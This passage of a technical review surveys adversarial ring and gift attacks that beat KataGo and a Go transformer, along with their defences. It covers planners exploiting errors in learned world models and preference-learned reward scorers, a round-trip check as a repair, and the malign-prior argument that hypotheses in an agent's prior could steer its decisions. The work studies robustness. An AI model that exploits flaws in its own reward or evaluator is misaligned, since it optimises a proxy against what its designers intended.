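| Victim | Attack | Compute, as a share of the victim's | Attack's win rate, by victim's visits |
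|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | continuous (ring) | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | big (ring) | 9% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim | a9 (ring) | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine-round victim | atari (ring) | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Nine-round victim | stall (ring) | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
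| Transformer | transformer (ring) | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The adversaries used 600 visits per move, except in tests where they did not search. In those tests, the gift, atari and stall adversaries still won 13 to 29% of games against victims with 512 visits, so searching more than their victims does not fully explain their wins.

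### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. He added other ring positions as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. With this training, KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary.

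Wang and colleagues had already resumed training their adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023 and reached a win rate of 47% at 4,096 visits. The December 2023 network had received about three times as much of this defensive training. The continuous adversary, whose training kept switching to the latest KataGo network, still won 65% of its games against the December network at the same number of visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that the defensive training had stopped some of the other variants from working.

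The gift attack does not use a ring. Its adversary started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to build one. The attack leads KataGo to offer two stones for no good reason. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids this, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The input to KataGo's network includes the moves that this rule forbids, and the exchange would not have benefited KataGo even without the rule.

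In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift adversary won none of its 200 games against that network at 512 visits. The researchers then trained the big adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The big adversary started from the one that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network. The extra training took 293 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 processors, about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary's win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, copied its attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

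The May 2024 network is the newest one the researchers attacked. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network that month, so these results do not show how well later versions resist attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was an automated series of nine training rounds, starting from the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the researchers trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. While the victim trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general strength. In ordinary play at 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 rating points weaker than the original network but still far stronger than any human.

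Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept beating adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because games against all of them remained in its training data. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were weak players that relied on a single attack.

The final adversary, a9, still beat the final victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries used rings and differed mainly in the ring's size, its location and the shape of the stones inside it. The victim had to learn each variant separately, whereas a human who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before losing the ring.

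A real attacker might not have access to the intermediate versions of the victim, so the researchers trained two more adversaries against only the final victim, starting from versions of the original cyclic adversary. Both rediscovered ring attacks. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture, which Go players call atari. The stall adversary starts by passing several times. Both did well at 512 visits but rarely won at 4,096.

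### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information spreads across the board layer by layer. Such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule may fail on a large ring. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each patch can use information from every other patch within a single layer. If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer should avoid it.

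A transformer trained by self-play and searching with 65,536 visits played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. One estimate puts it slightly above the best human rating, but the version that played humans ran many searches in parallel, which weakens play somewhat. An adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games with another ring attack.

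The 467% compute share makes this attack look more compute-intensive than it was. Most of that compute went into training the original cyclic adversary, which the researchers reused, and the transformer took little compute to train compared with KataGo. Adapting the adversary took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary, which loses to amateurs, won some games against the transformer, though only 2.5% at 512 visits.

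Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's figure fell to 1.7%, which is about right. Quadrupling the search to 2,048 visits was enough to correct the error in this small position. With the ring intact, the transformer then gave White only 6.5%.

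### Which attacks survive more search

The gift attack quickly becomes less effective once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. The attack works only if KataGo searches enough near the two stones to rate the exchange highly, but not enough to find the loss that follows. The loss comes a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake, so extra search soon finds it. Pelrine carried out the attack when KataGo played without search, but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits.

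In a ring attack, the capture can come many more moves after the mistake. The attack works best when KataGo searches moves away from the ring. This explains why the big adversary and a9 still win so often at 65,536 visits.

The atari and stall attacks also use rings, but both fade as search deepens. In the atari attack, the losing move fills the ring's last liberty, so the capture follows immediately. A somewhat larger search should find that capture, which may explain why the attack fades, though the researchers do not test this. They suggest instead that the outcome depends on how long an adversary trains and which earlier adversary it starts from. Neither explanation fits all the cases. The stall and big adversaries both started from strong ring attackers and trained on similar schedules, but only the big adversary's attack survived deeper search.

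An adversary's low success rate at high visits does not prove that a program is safe there, because the adversary may have missed an attack that works against deeper search. Only the adversary that attacked the transformer trained against more than 1,024 visits in this study. The atari adversary could not beat the nine-round victim at 8,192 visits, but a9 beat the same victim at 65,536.

One proposed test of whether search corrects a weakness compares how much extra search a program needs to beat the adversary with how much it needs to beat a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. All the defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies.

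### What the defences achieve

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The continuous adversary's drop from 65% to 3% also shows that adding a few positions can work well.

The defences also increased the compute needed for new attacks. The original cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, the big adversary 3,671 and the a9 adversary 7,337, again counting the earlier adversaries they started from. The atari adversary used 1,401 GPU-days and stopped improving with a win rate of only 4% at 4,096 visits.

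But the compute used to train KataGo also grew. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original adversary used 10% of its victim's compute. (Wang and colleagues' figure of 14% rests on a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.) The big adversary used 9%, so by this measure the network of May 2024 was no harder to attack than the undefended one. The nine-round victim was harder to attack, with a9 using 26% of its compute. These figures are upper limits on the compute needed, because a better training method might find an equally good attack with less.

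Search helped more in one study of a card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, in which players cannot see each other's hands. The champion program, ByteRL, plays from its network without search. Rubin built agents that sample possible hands and decks for the opponent, plan a full turn, simulate the opponent's reply and score the result with a value network. These agents won between 50.5% and 59.6% of games against ByteRL, depending on the assumption they used about the opponent's deck.

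Rubin then trained an attacker against each program. The attacker's win rate settled at 90.1% against ByteRL, but at 61.9% and 69.3% against two of the search agents. This supports the view that search makes a program harder to exploit, and is consistent with search defeating the gift attack in Go.

However, the study does not isolate the effect of search, because the search agents used different networks from ByteRL and Rubin did not attack the same network with its search switched off. Each result also comes from a single training run. The agent that sampled 64 possible worlds lost more often to its attacker than the one that sampled 16. That difference may be chance, but it is not evidence that more search would help. Both agents lost well over half their games, so the attacker had found something to exploit in each.

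### Why the weakness keeps returning

The transformer result is strong evidence that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness. A convolutional network trained in the same way was also highly vulnerable to the transformer's adversary, so the attack does not depend on details of the transformer. The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to follow a large ring. But rings have less room to spread on smaller boards, and the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board and misjudged the 11 by 11 position. A much deeper transformer might still do better.

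The type of network may have some effect. At equal playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary than the convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, in which a network that combines convolution with a transformer was more robust than a purely convolutional network of similar size. The combined network still failed on some ring positions.

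Self-play is a more likely cause, because it rarely produces rings. The transformer also learned through self-play, which would explain why it has the same weakness. Its vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing as it got stronger.

But lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, because the nine-round victim played many games against ring attackers and still lost to new variants. The network seems to learn particular ring shapes rather than the general rule that any amateur can use. The weakness may therefore arise from self-play but survive adversarial training because neural networks generalise poorly from these examples. The experiments cannot fully separate these two causes, because every program tested used both self-play and a deep network.

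One proposed remedy is population-based training, in which a program trains against a varied collection of opponents instead of only its latest self. In one such method, PSRO, each new member of the collection learns to beat a mixture of the existing ones, so training rewards strategies that exploit them, such as the ring attack. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, instead uses a learning rule designed to approach an equilibrium, where no opponent can gain by exploiting it. Tseng and colleagues suggest both approaches but do not test them in Go.

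The nine-round defence resembles a small version of population training, since each victim learned from games against all the earlier adversaries. Its partial success suggests that a larger and more varied population could help, but all its adversaries used rings, and each took a lot of compute to train. Such a population would be more practical if attackers could be trained faster or if the network could learn the general defence from a few examples.

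A defender could also replace the frozen program with one that keeps learning during the attack. It would still lose the games it needed to learn from, but it could correct weaknesses as the adversary found them. The defender would then benefit from how little effort it takes to defend against a known attack.

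## Do planners exploit their own evaluators when no opponent is present?

The cyclic adversary had to search for positions that KataGo misjudged. A planner that optimises against a learned model or reward can find errors in that model or reward without an opponent, because the plans it rates highest are often overrated (the optimizer's curse).

Suppose the traveller's map shows a tunnel worth 12, but the tunnel has collapsed and is really worth 0. A planner that never examines the tunnel takes the hill road and gets 7. Expectimax examines every option, takes the tunnel and gets 0. Under the agent's own model, expectimax's planning error is 0 and the other planner's is 5, but the other planner gets 7 more.

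In 2018, Arumugam and colleagues called this "planner overfitting". Extending a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, they built models of small random environments from a few recorded trajectories, computed the best policy for each model, and tested it in the true environment. Policies did better there when the planner discounted future rewards more heavily than the task did. With more data, the best discount for planning moved closer to the task's own. In a simulated moon landing, policy networks with more hidden units kept scoring higher in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual task.

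Boney, Di Palo and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), for planners that optimise a sequence of actions through a learned model. They constrained the plans with a second network trained on the same trajectories as the model. This improved planning with both gradient-based and gradient-free optimisers.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. When policies may change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the environment rates them all equal. But a reversed pair does harm only if the search settles on the worse policy, and measuring how often this happens requires experiments.

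### Plans that get worse as the search continues

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this in latent world models. Such a model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state changes when the agent acts. The planner receives an image of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. That distance is the plan's predicted cost.

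Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each iteration, it samples 300 action sequences from a probability distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and refits the distribution to those. After 30 iterations, it returns the distribution's mean as a 25-action plan. They also tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which gives better-scoring samples more weight.

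Most benchmarks report only how an episode ends after the agent has had chances to replan. Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan from every iteration in the simulator, each time from the same starting point. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. When CEM planned with the DINO-WM world model, its plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

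In seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if any iteration's plan succeeded, even by luck. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point but only about 83 at its best iteration, so even that iteration failed on about a third of them. The drop in success rate from 56% to 39% is a more conservative measure. For CEM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the rate fell only from 68% to 64%.

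On Wall, the researchers traced the failures to an error in the model's training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames, but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimates how far an action moves the agent, and CEM amplified this error by finding plans that exploited it with actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the same planner succeeded in 82% of problems and lost only 5% of those it had solved.

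Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on Cube, because most actions in the failing plans were already within that range, and the model mispredicted the effect of combining them.

The model's own output gave almost no sign that a plan would fail. Given a random working plan and a random failing one, the predicted cost identified the working plan 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, barely better than chance. The predicted outcomes of failing plans also looked realistic, since they lay close to the training data.

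### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a repair based on the fact that a plan's actions should match the movement the model predicts. The world model predicts one state for every block of five actions, so the check works on blocks:

1. Before planning, a small network learns from recorded data to look at two consecutive latent states and estimate the sum of the five actions between them.
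2. During planning, the world model predicts the states that each candidate plan would lead to, as usual.
3. The small network reads the action sums back from those predicted states.
4. The planner compares these sums with the sums of the actions it actually planned, and adds a penalty to the predicted cost for any mismatch.

For a plan $a$ with $H$ blocks, the new cost is

$$\tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\,\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\|^2 .$$

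Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $\hat z_t$ a predicted state, $g$ the small network, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the actions in block $t$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If a bad plan's predicted cost is 0.2 lower than a good plan's, the planner will choose the good plan only if the bad plan's penalty is more than 0.2 higher.

The check uses sums because the individual actions can't be determined from two states. For example, moving right for the first two steps of a block and then waiting can lead to the same place as waiting first and moving right for the last two. In TwoRoom, another navigation task, a network could predict the sums almost perfectly, but it predicted single actions no better than always guessing their average would.

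| World model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost by the final plan | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
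| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

The check improved all seven planners in the table, five of them significantly. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two settings where the researchers timed it, and it required no retraining of the world model and no knowledge of the error in the Wall data.

The repair brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and five of them had a lower success rate with it. JEPA-WM on PushT, for example, succeeded 52% of the time with the repair and 67% without it. The researchers therefore advise first testing whether a planner needs the repair.

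The check also doesn't make long searches safe. CEM's success rate on Wall with the check fell from 76% to 65% when the number of iterations doubled from 30 to 60. The planner minimises the combined cost, so a longer search may find plans that the world model and the small network are both wrong about.

### Rewards learned from preferences

In Wall, the error was in the predicted movement. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied errors in the reward instead. Their planner used the true simulator to predict movement, so in the main experiments any harm from the learned evaluator came from the scorer, a network that learned the reward from people's preferences. It was trained on pairs of short clips, each pair labeled with the better clip, to make the preferred clips score higher.

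The planner was MPPI. At each step it started from the plan of a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour, and made 256 noisy copies of that plan, each 20 steps long. It averaged the copies with weights proportional to $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$, where $\hat J$ is the scorer's rating and $\lambda$ is a temperature, and executed the first action of the result. Lowering $\lambda$ puts more weight on the top-rated plans, so the search optimizes the rating more aggressively. Bakshi and Bose call the search gentle at $\lambda=3$ and hard at $\lambda=0.01$.

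Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of them, respectively. For a robot arm, a program that imitates a noisy human supplied most of the labels and agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs themselves, with the clips in random order, and were right on more than 97% of the pairs they decided.

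As a control, they ran the same planner with a perfect scorer, the true reward. The table gives average true returns.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
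| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the learned scorer, hard search did worse than gentle search in every row, and worse than not searching at all. With human labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. Hard search did far better with the perfect scorer on most tasks, so it is not harmful in itself. On Hopper, though, the return fell from 575 to 396 as the search got harder, even with the perfect scorer, because the robot tended to fall over in a way that a 20-step plan could not predict.

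Harder search still helped in a task where the arm opens a window. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned plan does little damage in this task, and the scorer chose among the noisy copies well enough to more than make up for that damage.

More labels sometimes solved the problem. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but it still lowered the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

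### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual test of a scorer is its accuracy on labelled pairs held out from training. The scorer with 500 drawer labels got 88% of these right, but when it ranked 256 variations of a single plan for the planner, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The Hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 per step on the recorded data, but reached 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

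The human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but produced the worst planning. In 55 of the 300 pairs, the labeller could not tell the two options apart, which seems to explain the failure. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When only the other 245 were in true order, it never did. A planner needs close comparisons to choose among similar plans, but people find these the hardest to judge, and accuracy measured on decided pairs leaves them out.

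Tian and colleagues found something similar in a world model. When they recomputed some of LeWM's internal statistics on TwoRoom, its prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that CEM lost rose from 7% to 10%. Although that rise is small, the large gain in accuracy did not prevent the losses.

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much a planner can lose when its scorer misjudges the proposals. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the apparent gain of the selected plans over the average proposal, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scorer's error across proposals. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best $k$ of $N$ plans, the true gain is at least

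$$\hat\Delta-\sigma\sqrt{\frac Nk-1}.$$

An error shared by every plan does not affect the choice between them. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Choosing at random from the higher-scoring half of 256 plans gives an apparent gain of 0.8 and a guaranteed gain of 0.3. Choosing the highest-scoring plan gives an apparent gain of 2.8, but a loss of 5.2 in the worst case. With 10,000 plans, the apparent gain from choosing the highest-scoring one rises only to about 3.9, while the worst-case loss grows to about 46.

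The worst case occurs only when the scorer's error is concentrated on the plan it rates highest. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to the plans' true quality, choosing the highest-rated of 256 plans would gain about 2.1 on average. In ten of the thirteen experimental settings, hard search gained more on average than the cautious rule derived from the bound, but at its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

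The cautious rule needs an estimate of $\sigma$, which Bakshi and Bose obtained from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, ranked by true return. The resulting planner succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks, but its return was only 86 to 94% of the cloned policy's return without search. On a real robot, a person would have to rank the pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, partly because the scorer had learned that person's mistakes.

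Collecting labels from states the planner visits helped more. When half of the 500 drawer labels came from the planner's own episodes, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

### A case without extra exploitation

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for the same effect and did not find it. A simulated robot had to reach goals without touching hazards, planning with a model learned entirely from recorded data. Younger's method starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search, approximates the problem near that plan with a simpler one that can be solved exactly, and repeats this until no small change improves the plan. One might expect this method to exploit the learned model's errors more than sampling does, because it follows the model's gradients.

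To test this, Younger compared each plan's predicted return with the return the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the return, on average by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. The gradient-based method's average error was within the range for the sampling planners at 10 and 20 steps. At 30 steps it was 0.02 above that range, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

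Younger attributes the optimism to the value function, which is designed to estimate the results of the better actions in the data instead of the average ones. The gap is large, since the method collected only about 1.3 in reward per episode on the easier task with a horizon of 10. But if the gap is about the same for every plan, it does not affect which plan the planner picks.

However, the comparison leaves out many of the failures. It uses only steps that come at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, and an episode ends as soon as the robot touches a hazard. In runs with a safety margin, about two thirds of these accidents happened within the first 300 steps, so those episodes contribute almost nothing. The test also compares the planners only with each other, so although it supports the claim that the gradient-based method exploited the model no more than sampling did, it cannot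 show that none of the planners exploited it.

### What could explain the difference

The type of optimiser does not explain why the three studies' results differ, because all three used CEM and MPPI. Their horizons were also similar, at 25 actions, 20 steps and 10 to 30 steps. The horizon does matter in principle, since *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a safe horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur. But in the preference study, hard search still mostly lost at other horizons.

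Replanning helps against some errors. When a robot moves differently than predicted, it can plan again from its observed position. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70%. But observing the new state does not correct a wrong reward, and the planners in the preference study failed even though they replanned at every step.

Data coverage probably matters more. Younger's models learned from about a million recorded steps per task, including many accidents, and the value function learned only from actions in the data. The preference scorers had at most 2,000 labelled pairs, and more labels made search safe on the drawer task. But coverage is not the whole explanation, because harder search helped in the window task, where most of the states were outside the labelled data even without search.

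The inequality from the preference study suggests a better explanation, that the damage depends on how much the error varies among the plans being compared. On Wall, the error grows with the size of the actions, so the search can increase it by choosing larger ones. In Younger's tasks, the error may be nearly the same for every plan, but this is a guess because he measured only the plans the robot executed.

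### Would exact planning do better?

Bagatella and Martius studied false peaks in the value function, which a longer search can correct if its predictions are accurate. A longer search can't correct errors in the predictions or rewards, because it has no more accurate information to replace them with.

For the latent world models, exact planning would probably do worse than a short CEM search in the settings where CEM found working plans and then replaced them with failing ones. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier working one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost, so an exact planner would also have rejected the working plan. It might have found a third plan that worked and had an even lower predicted cost, but there is little reason to expect this, since tripling the samples per iteration brought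 no significant gain. With the corrected Wall model, exact planning would have much less error to exploit.

The preference study is the clearest case of better optimisation giving a worse result. Bakshi and Bose also tried a version of CEM, which was the strongest optimiser when it had the perfect scorer. With the learned scorer it had the worst results on the arm, earning 68 on the plate task and never succeeding, whereas MPPI under hard search earned 436. An exact planner with the same scorer would probably do badly there too, though it might well do better than gentle search on the window task. The outcome on HalfCheetah is harder to predict, because CEM earned 423 with learned scorers, more than MPPI's 262 under hard search.

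It is unclear whether Younger's planners exploit their own evaluators. His method never accepts a change that makes its starting plan worse under the model, and at horizons of 20 and 30 steps it achieved higher returns than samplers with the same computing time, which suggests that better optimisation can raise returns. However, drawing far more samples did not reliably help. At a horizon of 20, increasing the number of sequences per round from 512 to about 95,000 lowered MPPI's average return from 2.07 to about 1.7 and CEM's from 2.58 to about 1.4, judging by the differences he reports. He does not test whether those drops are significant, and each figure comes from 30 episodes with a single model.

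## Could a hypothesis in the agent's own prior steer its planner?

The planners that exploited their own evaluators each relied on one learned model. An agent that plans with a mixture of hypotheses has a further weakness, because one hypothesis might predict well for a long time and then distort the agent's choices. An approximate planner might give that hypothesis more or less influence than its posterior weight warrants.

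### AIXI and its mixture

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, runs expectimax on a universal mixture of all computable environments:

$$\xi_U(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}).$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ and $a_{1:t}$ are the percepts and actions of the first $t$ cycles, and $K(\rho)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis $\rho$. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

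Veness and colleagues restate a bound on this mixture's errors: if the true environment $\mu$ is computable, the expected squared prediction errors add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ over all cycles. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 693 however long the agent runs, so its predictions must eventually become accurate. But the bound covers only predictions about the actions the agent takes, so the agent can stay wrong forever about an action it never tries.

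### A version that runs

No computer can evaluate the universal mixture. Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, an agent that replaces it with a smaller mixture and expectimax with tree search.

The smaller mixture consists of prediction suffix trees. The agent writes its history as a string of bits, and each tree looks at the most recent bits to decide which of its leaves applies. The leaf predicts the next bit from what has followed that context before. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives a one the probability

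$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1},$$

which is 0.7 after one zero and three ones. Trees with shorter descriptions get more prior weight, as in AIXI. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the length of context they may use, but an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact weighted sum in time proportional to that length. It can do this because at each node a tree either stops or splits in two, so the sum for a node follows from the sums for its two children.

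The search, ρUCT, is UCT over whole histories. Whenever it samples a percept from the mixture, it updates the mixture as if that percept had occurred, and it undoes the updates when the simulation ends. The planner's value estimate for an action can therefore include the benefit of what the agent would learn from it, provided that benefit arrives within the search horizon.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine small domains without telling it the rules. It played noughts and crosses against a random opponent, three-card Kuhn poker against an equilibrium player, rock-paper-scissors against a player with a predictable habit, and a version of Pacman in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. The other domains were mazes, a grid, and two puzzles about a tiger behind a door. While learning, the agent ran 500 simulations per decision and looked 2 to 12 cycles ahead. Veness and colleagues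 report that the agent matched or beat two rival learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ.

They also claim that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in the long run if the next percept depends by a fixed rule on only a limited stretch of recent history and the agent can recover from any mistake. They concede that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because their theorem covers a countable class of hypotheses and the agent's class is uncountable. The claim also relies on the search converging, which 500 simulations don't guarantee.

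### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, condenses the argument: many of the programs in the prior contain agents with preferences, and those agents will try to influence the prior and will succeed. (The Solomonoff prior is the universal prior used for prediction.)

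A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them until intelligent life appears. Suppose a civilisation in such a world realises that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. It could simulate those agents' surroundings and reproduce what they observe. The program containing the civilisation would then predict the agents' observations well and gain posterior weight. When the agents face an important decision, the civilisation could alter the simulation to change what they expect.

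This hypothesis may still matter despite its complexity, because the honest hypothesis also needs many bits to pick out one particular sensor from everything in the universe. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that the simulators would care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis needs almost no extra bits for part of this information. The post compares the remaining bits each hypothesis needs and finds that neither is clearly simpler.

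The argument has drawn two main replies. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so no civilisation inside a program can simulate anyone who uses it. The civilisation can only study a computable substitute, and nobody has shown that steering the substitute would steer the prior. *Changing my mind* concedes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but says it requires a simple simulated world that evolves life fairly early, with inhabitants who have vast computing power and care about other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without an intervention. The post guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

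Most of this debate is about prediction. An agent that also plans is vulnerable in another way, because a hypothesis can make false predictions about actions the agent is unlikely to choose. A commenter on *Changing my mind* mentions this in passing.

Suppose hypotheses with 80% of the mixture's weight value action A at 60 and action B at 50. A hypothesis with the other 20% also values B at 50 but predicts that A would permanently end all reward. The mixture then values A at 48, so exact expectimax takes B without making any planning error. Since the agent never takes A, it never sees the prediction fail, and the hypothesis keeps its weight. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, cites a 2015 paper by Leike and Hutter that shows failures caused by universal priors.

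### The limit that exact planning sets

Exact planning, however, limits how much a hypothesis with small weight can steer the planner. Suwandi notes that, for any fixed policy, the mixture's distribution over futures is the weighted average of its hypotheses' distributions. The limit below follows directly from this identity, and the examples illustrate it with invented numbers.

Call the hypothesis $\nu$, its posterior weight $w$, and the rest of the mixture $\xi'$, rescaled so that its weights add up to 1. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible total return. An expected return is an average over futures, so for any policy $\pi$

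$$V_\xi(\pi)=w\,V_\nu(\pi)+(1-w)\,V_{\xi'}(\pi),$$

$$\bigl|V_\xi(\pi)-V_{\xi'}(\pi)\bigr|=w\,\bigl|V_\nu(\pi)-V_{\xi'}(\pi)\bigr|\le wR.$$

If the hypothesis has weight $w$ and returns span a range $R$, it can shift the value of a policy by at most $wR$. With $w=0.001$ and returns between 0 and 100, the shift is at most 0.1. The hypothesis can reverse a choice between two policies only if their values under the rest of the mixture differ by at most $wR/(1-w)$, which is about 0.1 in this example.

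The limit still holds when the planner updates the hypotheses' weights inside the search tree. On a branch that only $\nu$ predicts, the weight of $\nu$ rises to 1, but the mixture assigns all such branches a total probability of at most $w$.

The limit doesn't protect the planner if returns can be arbitrarily large. The treasure of 1,000 that drew the traveller into the valley had a weight of only 1%, but it raised the valley's value by almost 10. The limit also doesn't refute the malign-prior argument. Many hypotheses that push in the same direction have as much influence as one hypothesis with their total weight, and a premise of the argument is that this total is large.

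### A fixed evaluator at the cut-off

The limit survives if the planner searches exactly for $d$ steps and then uses an evaluator $u$. The estimate for a policy is now the average of

$$r_1+\dots+r_d+u(h_d)$$

over the possible histories $h_d$. If $u$ is a fixed function with bounded values, this is again the average of a bounded quantity. The same derivation applies, with $R$ now the range of that quantity.

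However, the limit now applies to the planner's estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator leads the planner to rate one plan at 60.05 and another at 60, but the second is really worth 50. A hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can shift the comparison by 0.1, which is enough to make the planner choose the second plan, and the agent loses 10. Under exact planning, the gap between the plans would be 10, and the same shift could not change the choice. A weak hypothesis can therefore do more damage when the evaluator wrongly rates two plans as nearly equal.

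### One hundred simulations

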